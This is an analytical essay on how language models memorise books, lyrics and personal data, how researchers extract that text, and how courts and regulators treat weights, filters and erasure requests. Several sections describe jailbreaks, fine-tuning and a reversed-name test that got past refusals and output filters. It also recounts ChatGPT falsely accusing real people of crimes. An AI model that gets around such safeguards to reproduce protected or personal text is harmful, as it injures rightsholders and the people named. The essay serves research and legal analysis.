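| Length of match | Fine-tuned on Murakami, tested on other authors | Fine-tuned and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
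| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

In the Murakami experiment, coverage averaged 49%, and matches of at least 50 words accounted for 5.6% of that coverage, or roughly 3% of the text. In the same-author experiment, they accounted for less than 1%.

Short matches are unreliable even when nobody supplies a summary. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, on Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced ten-token continuations from outside its training data about 24% as often as continuations from inside it. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives, even though ten tokens are usually longer than five words.

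Cooper quotes an earlier version of the paper, and the current version addresses part of the criticism. Liu and colleagues now estimate how much coverage arises by chance by comparing each book with outputs that the fine-tuned models wrote for unrelated books. Average coverage in this comparison was 11%, well below 35% and 49%. Chance alone therefore does not explain the results, but the comparison does not fully answer the objection about summaries, because an output about an unrelated plot is less likely to share phrases with the book than an output about the same plot. Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how closely a summary followed its passage and how much text the model reproduced. But they measured reproduction by the longest match, so this result supports the findings about long passages more than the coverage figures.

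Another of their findings is better evidence against leakage. About 40% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the part summarized, and a summary of one scene is very unlikely to supply that many consecutive words from another.

A more direct check would be to summarise new books that the models cannot have seen and calculate coverage in the same way. Without that check, 85 to 90% coverage is weak evidence that a model has memorised nearly all of a book. The evidence is much stronger for a few titles. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of more than 50 words, and 44% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Even these totals combine thousands of separate outputs, and a reader without the original would not know which fragments were accurate or how to put them together.

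### Refusals and filters

The three studies provide good evidence that refusal training can hide memorised text without removing it. The clearest evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released versions from before and after it trained the model to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues found coverage of up to 92% in the earlier version, including one exact passage of 2,680 words. Coverage in the later version was between 10.5% and 24.5%, but rose to between 50% and 80% after they fine-tuned it on Murakami's novels. Those novels could not have taught the model the other authors' books, so the text must have survived Meta's training. Refusals probably don't explain the whole drop, since that training also taught the model to answer requests instead of continuing a text.

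GPT-4.1 is a similar example, without any change to the weights. In the main experiment with the Harry Potter book, it refused to continue after the first chapter. A more intensive search that used more of the original text recovered more of the books. The refusal had stopped one method of extraction, so the 4% in the table is a poor guide to how much the model had memorised.

The refusals were still useful. It took thousands of attempts to get GPT-4.1 to produce any of the Harry Potter book, and then it stopped early. In the fine-tuning study, the unmodified GPT-4o turned plot summaries into original prose. Someone using either model normally would have been unlikely to receive a chapter of a novel. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 offered less protection, because a user could get long passages by asking for them directly.

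Output filters are harder to assess from outside, because users cannot always tell why an answer is short or missing, whereas a refusal in words probably comes from the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception. In both studies of commercial models, Google's interface sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice about reciting existing material. Ahmed and colleagues found settings that made this less frequent, and still recovered three-quarters of the Harry Potter book. The filter evidently blocked some copied text but let much more through.

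Gemini's output filter also kept working after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues received empty answers for books including *Sapiens*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, and they say the filter lowered some of Gemini's scores. This seems to conflict with their claim that fine-tuning bypasses output filters.

Google's notices named the book and the position of the match. The researchers conclude that Google must keep copies of these works for its filter as well as in the model. It must at least keep a record linking passages to titles, but that could be an index of fragments rather than the full text. Neither study measured how often the filter blocks legitimate quotations for ordinary users.

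### From extraction to storage

In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from, and Google told it that no copy of the training data is present in the model (both quoted by Liu and colleagues). The extraction results are hard to reconcile with a broad reading of those statements.

Extracting text from a model shows that the model stored it only if other sources, such as the prompt, can be ruled out. A chatbot that repeats a sentence on request shows only that it can follow instructions. In a less obvious case, Cooper and colleagues used a program that searches for a prompt that will produce a chosen sentence, and it made Llama 2 13B produce a famous remark by the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same program also made the model produce a remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, which took place long after its training. The model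 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this method could not show it.

They propose comparing each passage with similar ones that the model has never seen. Suppose researchers have N such control passages and calculate the probability that the model generates each of them. For the passage under suspicion, they then compute

p̂ = (1 + number of controls with a probability at least as high) / (N + 1)

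If none of 999 controls scores as high as the suspect passage, p̂ is 0.001. If the researchers report memorisation only when p̂ is 0.01 or less, they will wrongly report at most 1% of unseen passages as memorised, on average. This guarantee holds only if the controls are comparable to the suspect passage, which is difficult to arrange for a famous novel. The method also accounts for the misleading prompts, because a prompt that gives away the answer raises the controls' scores too.

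Cooper and colleagues adapted the method to single books by comparing each with a similar book from outside the training data. They found that a 50-token passage could count as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B even when the model's probability of producing it was as low as 10⁻²⁷. Obtaining such a passage by asking repeatedly would take about 10²⁷ attempts on average, so a model can store text that is practically impossible to extract this way. They suggest reserving the term "extractable memorisation" for passages that pass the comparison and that a user could almost certainly obtain within a realistic number of attempts.

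The distinction helps answer the common objection that people recover books only by going to unusual lengths. According to heise online's *Autocomplete*, OpenAI made a similar complaint about how the *New York Times* obtained whole articles from ChatGPT for its lawsuit. The objection is a weak argument against storage when the recovered passages are long. The jailbreaks that Ahmed and colleagues used contained no text from the rest of the book, and while thousands of attempts might produce a short match by luck, they would not produce 6,658 nearly exact words.

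The claim that a model stores text applies only to the passages that researchers recovered from it. Ahmed and colleagues therefore say that a model memorised an entire book in only four cases, all of them books that they recovered almost completely from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The effort required matters more to the question of harm. Few people would spend $120 and send hundreds of requests to get a flawed copy of a book they could buy for much less. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* says that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book." It suggests that a user who runs thousands of prompts to obtain a copy should bear some of the responsibility, and that the case against the developer is stronger when simple prompts are enough.

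By that standard, the evidence differs between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced most of the Harry Potter book for $2.44 without a jailbreak. Liu and colleagues warn that a customer who fine-tunes a model to imitate an author might receive copied passages without wanting them. The customer would have no easy way to notice unless a filter caught the match.

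## Courts on whether a model contains a copy

Copyright covers several acts, and an output filter affects only some of them. A model's developer copies works to build a training set, stores and perhaps distributes the trained weights, and shows answers to users. If only the answers can infringe, a filter that reliably blocks copied passages may be enough. If the weights are a copy, the developer infringes by keeping them on a server, even if no user sees a copied line. A later filter cannot make unlawful training lawful, although American judges have considered filters when deciding whether training was lawful.

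In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether weights can be a copy, and gave opposite answers.

### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and the children's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". GEMA got the lyrics without a jailbreak. According to a summary by the law professor Achim Förster (2026), ChatGPT reproduced them exactly or almost exactly when told that it was an expert on lyrics and asked for the words of a named song.

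Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) first had to decide whether the models had memorised the lyrics. In its judgment of 11 November 2025, published as *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), it held that judges can establish this by comparing the original lyrics with the model's answer to a simple prompt. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and a prompt containing little more than a title could not have supplied them.

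The court then asked whether memorisation is a reproduction under German law, which requires that a work be physically fixed and at least indirectly perceptible to people. It found that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters, or weights, and that a user could perceive them by asking the model for them. OpenAI had argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training set as a whole. According to the law firm CMS, the court held that it did not matter that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters, because the model could still produce them in recognisable form.

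OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU copyright law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts and data to find information such as patterns and trends. The exception allows people to copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court applied the exception to the copies OpenAI made while assembling its training data but not to the training itself. The court reasoned that analysis extracts information from a work without reducing the owner's ability to sell it, whereas memorising whole lyrics in a model copies the work itself.

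OpenAI also argued that users are responsible for the answers because they write the prompts. LG München I accepted that a provider can lose control over an output that a user provokes, but found that OpenAI had not lost control here because the prompts were so simple. The court thus distinguished ordinary use from deliberate evasion, much as engineers do when they test a filter.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and its answers without GEMA's consent, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI must also disclose information about its use of the lyrics and pay damages. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that GEMA lost one claim, that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the appeal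 was still pending when Bristows published *GEMA v Suno* (2026) in August.

In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Jakub Wyczik argues that the court mistook a side effect of training for copying. On this view, the ruling stretches the meaning of "reproduction" and undermines the mining exception, which EU legislators created to let people analyse works without negotiating a licence for each. Developers cannot easily tell in advance which texts a model will memorise, so an exception that disappears whenever memorisation occurs gives them little certainty.

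This is a good argument about how far the exception should reach, but it is less persuasive as an argument that the model contains no copy, since the owner of a lyric loses as much whether or not the developer meant to store it. The court's method of proof does limit the ruling, though. It shows that a model contains a text when a simple question makes the model reproduce it, which leaves open how the law should treat passages that only a statistical test can detect or that take thousands of attempts to extract.

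### Photographs in London

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its two most direct copyright claims, before the judge could rule on them. It dropped the claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It dropped the claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them, which gave Getty the same result as a court order.

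Getty was left with a claim of secondary infringement, which covers people who import or distribute an "article" that is an infringing copy. It argued that the downloadable model was such an article. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* explains that the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights could qualify. She rejected the claim because an infringing copy has to contain a copy.

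Getty replied that it was enough for the developer to have made copies while making the model. Smith disagreed, drawing on an older case about a memory chip in a games console. Such a chip becomes an infringing copy when a copied game is loaded into it, and "ceases to be an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). Smith found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained a copy, although exposure to copied photographs had changed them.

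The passages Sookman quotes also show that the London and Munich rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Smith said that by closing arguments the dispute was about an article that never contains or stores the copies used to make it. Getty was not trying to prove that Stable Diffusion had memorised particular photographs, whereas GEMA had proved memorisation of nine texts. An English judge given similar proof could apply Smith's test and find an infringing copy.

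Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (November 2026) reported that the case was about to go before the Court of Appeal. The court has not yet given its judgment.

### The second Munich ruling

The same chamber of the Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. Both sides agreed that Suno had trained the model on the six disputed works, according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music* (2026). The court found that Suno had used software that bypasses download restrictions to extract recordings from streams.

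The court again held that the model contained the works. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to JPEG pictures and MP3 recordings, which discard some detail and are still copies. This comparison answers the objections that a copy must be exact and that numbers cannot be a copy. It fits less well when the model produces a song once in a thousand attempts rather than reliably, because an MP3 file plays the same recording every time.

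PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026) reports that the court ordered Suno to stop copying the six works for training in the United States, storing them as parameters or other data structures inside the model, and offering that model in Germany. A filter could not satisfy the last order. The court also applied American law to the training and rejected the defence of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Bristows calls this the first European ruling that training done entirely outside the EU can lead to liability in Germany. The judgment was not yet enforceable when JUVE Patent reported it.

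### Filters and fair use in the United States

American judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much was taken, and the effect on the market for the original. Blocking copied output can affect how a judge views the purpose and the market harm, so filters have a role in American cases that they lack in Munich.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had retained compressed copies of the books, but he still found the training to be fair use. Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to filter inputs and outputs, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy. Alsup compared this to Google Books, which scanned whole books but limited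 users to snippets. He wrote that the authors would have had a different case if the outputs users saw had been infringing.

The ruling made filters valuable, but the later recovery of almost whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that the filters were less reliable than was assumed in the case. Those extractions required a jailbreak, however, and the ruling does not address whether copies that appear only after someone deliberately evades the filters would count against the developer.

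Filters also could not address how Anthropic had acquired many of the books. Alsup held that downloading millions of pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not fair use, whatever Anthropic later did with them. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require the company to destroy its models.

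Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which Richard Kadrey and 12 other authors had sued over the training of Llama. Meta had taken steps to stop Llama from repeating its training text. Meta's expert tried prompts designed to defeat those steps and never obtained more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. Chhabria concluded that Llama could not reproduce enough of the books to matter, and ruled for Meta.

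That finding depended heavily on who was suing. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised far more of the first Harry Potter book than of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, so J. K. Rowling might have presented very different evidence had she sued.

Chhabria also described a harm that no matching filter can prevent. A model trained on novels might help people produce so many competing novels that the originals sell less, even if none copies a sentence. Chhabria thought this argument would often defeat a fair use claim, but that the plaintiffs had presented no meaningful evidence for it. Alsup had dismissed much the same argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing works.

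A later ruling shows that a developer can lose a copyright case even if its product never shows users the copied material. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence. Ross had trained a legal research tool on material from Westlaw, a service owned by Thomson Reuters. The tool was a search engine that did not generate text, and the trial judge had found that its users never saw the Westlaw summaries. Ross still lost because it had copied the material to build a competing product. A developer whose model competes less directly with the works it trained on would have a better argument.

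None of these rulings settles whether weights are a copy. American law defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. In May 2025, the US Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of the third part of its report on copyright and AI. The Office, whose views do not bind the courts, wrote that the answer depends on whether the model has retained or memorised substantial protected expression, which is close to the position the Munich court later adopted. If the model has, even someone who had no part in the training may infringe by copying the weights. The Office also thought that guardrails that effectively keep infringing material from users should strengthen a developer's claim to fair use.

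Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They think this is the most likely result under current law but unsatisfying as policy. Lemley previously represented the defendants in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, though their prediction would not favour developers whose models readily reproduce books.

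The functional approach could make the legal status of the weights depend on the software around them. Suppose a company runs a model behind a good filter and then publishes the same weights. Extraction is difficult for the company's customers but easy for anyone who downloads the file. A court would have to decide which group's access matters. If it considered only the customers, the weights behind the filter might not count as a copy, even though identical weights elsewhere did.

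### Agreements to keep filters working

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, Concord and other music publishers sued because Claude reproduced song lyrics, and they asked for a preliminary injunction against both the outputs and the training. In January 2025, Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement between the two sides on output filters, which left the legal questions undecided. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails and apply them to new models and products. If the publishers find that the guardrails are failing, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and reply in writing, explaining how it will fix the problem or stating that it will not.

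The agreement let the publishers report failures without having to prove infringement each time. But Anthropic admitted nothing and did not have to change its weights. In March 2025, Lee refused the order against training because the publishers had not shown that training would cause them irreparable harm before a trial, but that dispute continued.

The EU has a broader version of this approach in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its copyright chapter contains five commitments. A signatory must

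- adopt a copyright policy and put it into practice;
- avoid bypassing paywalls and similar barriers when collecting data from the web, and exclude known piracy sites;
- respect machine-readable opt-outs, such as instructions in a website's robots.txt file;
- take proportionate technical measures to keep its models from reproducing training content in an infringing way, and forbid infringing uses in its terms;
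- name a contact and accept complaints from rightsholders.

The fourth commitment leaves the method open, so a company could meet it with a filter, refusal training or a training procedure that memorises less. It applies whether the company uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another business. For open-source models, the company must warn in the documentation that infringing uses are forbidden, instead of forbidding them in terms of use. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused. Signing does not establish compliance with copyright law, and a company could keep all five commitments and still infringe under the Munich court's reading.

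The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, may soon say more about the legal effect of such measures. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google because its Gemini chatbot had retrieved news articles from the web and used them in answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered an opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026) on 3 November. The judges do not have to follow it.

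Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles. He still concludes that the text-and-data-mining exception generally covers training. This is more favourable to developers than the Munich court's view, although his general conclusion may not extend to works that a model can recite. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar limits the exception by requiring developers to respect opt-outs and not to take works from obviously illegal sources or bypass technical protection.

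Szpunar proposes that the chatbot's answers may repeat the facts in an article but infringe if they recognisably reuse its wording to the point that the user no longer needs the original. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the provider is then responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter it credibly and effectively. Cornelißen points out that the opinion does not define adequate measures. An exact-match filter might not be enough, since a close paraphrase could still replace the original under this test.

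Retrieval also makes it harder to tell whether the weights contain a copy. In TechnoLlama's *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Andres Guadamuz argues that courts should judge training and output separately, because a chatbot that looks up an article may reproduce its wording without having trained on it. Retraining would not help in that case, and the only useful remedy would be a filter or a change to the retrieval system.

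### Filters, licences, retraining or withdrawal

If only the output infringes, a court can order the developer to block particular works and let its engineers choose how. This costs the developer little, and it can add works as complaints arrive. Rightsholders object that they have to find the failures themselves, in a system that only the developer can inspect. They must also trust that the filter will stay on. GEMA and the *Concord* publishers could at least test for failures by asking for their own lyrics, but testing would be much harder for the owner of thousands of obscure texts.

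If the weights are a copy, the developer can make them lawful by getting a licence. GEMA has offered one for AI companies since September 2024 and says that OpenAI has been unwilling to take it. A licence pays songwriters and spares the developer from altering the model, but it can cover only works whose owners can be identified and agree. Societies such as GEMA make this practical for music, but no single body could license everything a language model may have memorised from the web.

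OpenAI said the 2025 ruling concerned "a limited set of lyrics" and did not affect the millions of people in Germany who use its technology (JUVE Patent, *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*). This response has a serious argument about proportion behind it, because nine lyrics are a tiny part of what a model has learned and an order against the whole model would also take away its lawful uses. The songwriters can answer that a company selling a product that contains their work should still be liable, however much else the product contains. Damages and a licence fee would take account of both arguments better than a ban, since the amount can reflect how much the developer took.

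Without a licence, the developer would have to remove the lyrics from the weights. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognised how difficult this is but still held the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The firm expects companies to respond with output rules, filters, licences and retraining of future versions. Output rules and filters would address the part of the order about answers but not the part about storage.

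A summary of the case, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, describes the storage order as covering infrastructure located in Germany. A company might therefore avoid the order by keeping the weights on servers abroad and filtering the answers it sends to German users. The order against Suno would prevent this, because it forbids Suno to offer the model in Germany at all.

The Munich court accepted the outputs of simple prompts as proof that the weights contain a copy. A developer could use refusal training or a filter to block those outputs. The copy would remain in the weights, but GEMA could no longer show it from outside and would need the court to order access to the model.

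Withdrawing the model avoids these difficulties if the company controls every copy. American courts can also order infringing copies destroyed, and these might include a model's weights if judges decided that weights are copies. For an open-weight model, such an order would come too late to stop the weights from spreading, although under the Copyright Office's view, anyone who had already downloaded them might infringe by copying them again.

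## Blocked names and requests to be forgotten

Complaints about personal data, unlike copyright disputes, often concern statements that a model invented rather than copied. In early 2023, members of the public told Brian Hood, mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, that ChatGPT was naming him as a guilty party in a bribery scandal involving a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. The scandal was real, but Hood was the whistleblower. According to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023), he said he might sue OpenAI if it did not correct the false claims, including one that he had served time in prison.

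Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that OpenAI resolved it in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements before Hood's 28-day deadline. But The Courier, a local newspaper, reports that Hood dropped the case because he could not afford the tens of thousands of dollars it would cost. A note from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024) suggests that he dropped it around February 2024. Both accounts could be true if the filter blocked the statements but left a claim for damages unresolved.

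About a month after Hood's threat, a reader of the blog Techdirt noticed that ChatGPT broke whenever Hood's name came up. The block kept ChatGPT from repeating the false claim, but also from saying truthfully that Hood had exposed the bribery.

### The six names

The block attracted little attention until 26 November 2024, when someone on Reddit asked why ChatGPT would not write "David Mayer". Within days, users had listed six names with the same effect. ChatGPT would begin an answer, stop partway, delete the text already on the screen and show an error message, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

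This behaviour suggests an output filter. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's programming interface (API) or its testing site for developers, which give access to the models without all of ChatGPT's surrounding software. If OpenAI had trained the models to avoid the names, the effect would probably have appeared there too. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* also describes a test in which the user typed the name only backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. The chat still failed, so the filter was probably checking the answer.

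| Name | Known connection with ChatGPT | Status on 3 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | Threatened to sue over false bribery claims | Blocked |
| Jonathan Turley, law professor | Wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had produced a false claim of sexual harassment | Blocked |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection expert | Wrote in 2023 about using EU law to have his data deleted | Blocked |
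| Jonathan Zittrain, law professor | No known complaint | Blocked |
| David Faber, probably the American news anchor | No known complaint | Blocked |
| David Mayer, identity unknown | No known complaint | Unblocked |

In The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), an OpenAI spokesman said ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. The company also said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake and that it had fixed the problem. It did not comment on individual cases, so it never explained the other five names.

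Ars Technica inferred from Hood's case that the other names were probably on the list because of complaints about false answers. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called this speculation. The theory fits Hood, Turley and Scorza reasonably well, though Turley never sued and said that OpenAI had never contacted him. It does not fit Zittrain, who said he had not asked for a block and did not know why one existed. It also does not explain why ChatGPT could still name Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023.

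ChatGPT's own explanations of the block don't help. When The Independent asked it about the block for *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, ChatGPT mentioned privacy, biased data and incomplete datasets. A model normally receives no information about a filter that runs after it, so ChatGPT could draw only on its training data and the prompt.

### The cost to people who share a name

Matching names is less precise than matching code, because hundreds or thousands of people may share the name David Mayer, while two programmers are unlikely to write the same unusual 150 characters by chance. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. ChatGPT would stop, and the teacher might never find out which name caused it.

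A theatre professor in Manchester named David Mayer had already suffered from this kind of mistake, because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name as an alias. The mix-up disrupted his travel, froze his financial transactions and blocked his academic correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether the ChatGPT block was related to him.

A blocked name can also interfere with tasks that have nothing to do with the person. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the data company Scale AI, showed that a barely legible "David Mayer" in a picture of a maths problem was enough to end the chat. A website could likewise stop ChatGPT from summarising its pages by including one of the names, and articles about the blocks would do so by accident.

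The people on the list also lose visibility. Turley told The New York Times he found it chilling that ChatGPT could make false claims about scholars and then stop mentioning them at all once someone pointed out the error. A law professor whose name ChatGPT cannot write is missing from its reading lists and summaries of legal debates. Hood's constituents could not use ChatGPT to read about their mayor.

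A more precise filter would look for the false claim and not just the name. It would have to block "Hood went to prison for bribery" while allowing "ChatGPT falsely claimed that Hood went to prison for bribery", which contains almost the same words. String matching cannot do this reliably. Developers could use a classifier instead, but it would block some acceptable statements and miss some false ones, and somebody would have to supply the correct facts.

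### OpenAI's removal process

OpenAI now has a formal procedure, which its help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes. Anyone can apply, with or without an account. The applicant supplies

- the personal details that appear in ChatGPT's answers;
- links to specific chats in which they appear;
- detailed reasons why they are inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate;
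- proof of identity, such as a passport or other government document;
- an email address.

The applicant therefore has to find the false statement first. This is easy for someone who has asked ChatGPT about themselves and saved the chat, but much harder if the statement appeared in an employer's chat and the employer never mentioned it. The applicant must also give OpenAI more personal data to have some suppressed.

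OpenAI then weighs privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. Suppose a dentist wants ChatGPT to stop mentioning a fraud conviction from twenty years ago. The age of the conviction favours removal, and a later court decision overturning it would favour removal strongly. But OpenAI also considers whether information helps users assess someone who offers a professional service, as the dentist does. Other factors are how sensitive the information is, what harm it causes, whether it comes from an official register, and whether the person was a child at the time, and no single factor decides the outcome.

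When facts are disputed, OpenAI relies on the applicant's evidence and says it cannot investigate independently. Hood could have pointed to public records of his role, but a private person who has never appeared in a court record or a newspaper may have no evidence that an invented crime did not happen.

If OpenAI approves the request, it prevents the information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. On the help page, OpenAI does not promise to remove anything from the weights or training data, or explain how the block works. The block may be much narrower than those of 2024, since OpenAI asks applicants to specify whether they want to remove a name, an email address, a telephone number or a web address.

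Stopping the output makes particular sense because ChatGPT can search the web and use what it finds. Even if OpenAI deleted every report of the dentist's conviction from its training data and retrained the model, ChatGPT could still repeat the conviction from a newspaper article that remains online. An output filter can catch the statement whether it came from the weights or the newspaper. The article stays on the newspaper's site and in search engines, so the applicant has to approach those companies separately.

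OpenAI's remedy resembles the one in the 2014 Google Spain case, which made the right to be forgotten famous. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can require a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, though the pages themselves stay online. OpenAI's grounds for removal closely follow the court's wording, which covered information that is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive. The comparison with search engines became stronger in 2026, when the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a category that previously contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing (CHIP Online's *ChatGPT için kritik karar* (2026)). But the decision does not settle what data protection law requires, and ChatGPT can generate false biographies, which search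 engines do not usually do.

### Erasure and correction under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is the EU's main data protection law. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in several situations, for example when a company has processed their data unlawfully, no longer needs the data, or has no overriding reason to continue after the person objects. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.

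A model's weights contain no record of a person that a company could correct, as it could in a customer database, and the training data may not either. *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI for much of the EU, describes a case where this caused difficulty. In June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models, and later complained to the Dutch data protection authority about the reply. OpenAI explained that it does not link information in the training data to identities and has no index of people. It could search for a specific identifier, such as a verified email address, but that would not find every passage about the person.

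OpenAI searched for this person's email address and found nothing. It promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The promise did not cover existing models. The authority asked the complainant to say if they were dissatisfied, heard nothing, and closed the case in May 2025, nineteen months after the complaint. Closing the case was not a ruling that the offer satisfies the GDPR.

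Even finding a person's data is difficult. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a meeting between regulators and researchers that the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, held in July 2025. The researchers pointed out that people can write the same address in many ways, so a developer would have to find every version. The group also agreed that developers were not yet routinely using unlearning or retraining to meet requests to be forgotten, and most relied on suppression instead.

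### Whether the weights contain personal data

Whether these rights apply to the model itself depends on whether its weights contain personal data, a question similar to the one the Munich court answered for song lyrics. The GDPR treats storage as a form of processing. If the weights contain personal data, a company processes that data just by keeping the model on a server, and a person can demand changes to the model. Otherwise, the person can make demands only about the training data, the prompts and the answers.

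Hamburg's data protection authority took the second view in a discussion paper in July 2024. It argued that training breaks text into tokens and turns them into mathematical relationships that no longer refer to a particular individual. On this view, storing a language model does not count as processing personal data, so people cannot direct requests for access, correction or erasure at the model, though they can still make them about a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The authority also accepted that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR, but thought that a violation during training would not make later use of the model unlawful.

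In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to assess each case. For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant:

1. that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
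2. that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not.

The assessment covers all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. An output filter can help meet the second condition but does little for the first if outsiders can obtain the weights. A model that only a few employees can use may therefore pass more easily than the same model published online.

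Under the Board's Opinion, an authority can order a company that trained a model unlawfully to delete part of the training data or, where that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. But the Opinion lists measures that can reduce the effect on individuals, including output filters and attempts to remove or suppress personal data after training. It does not say that every successful erasure request requires a new model.

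In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 querying the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text. To verify the passages, they counted only long exact matches with a large collection of public web text. About 17% of the outputs they examined for personal information contained memorised details such as names, email addresses and telephone numbers. Their method made the model produce training data 150 times as often as in normal use (*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*).

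The researchers notified OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI then restricted the kind of request they had used, and 404 Media reported that such requests now violated the terms of service. This made the attack harder to repeat but left the memorised text in the weights.

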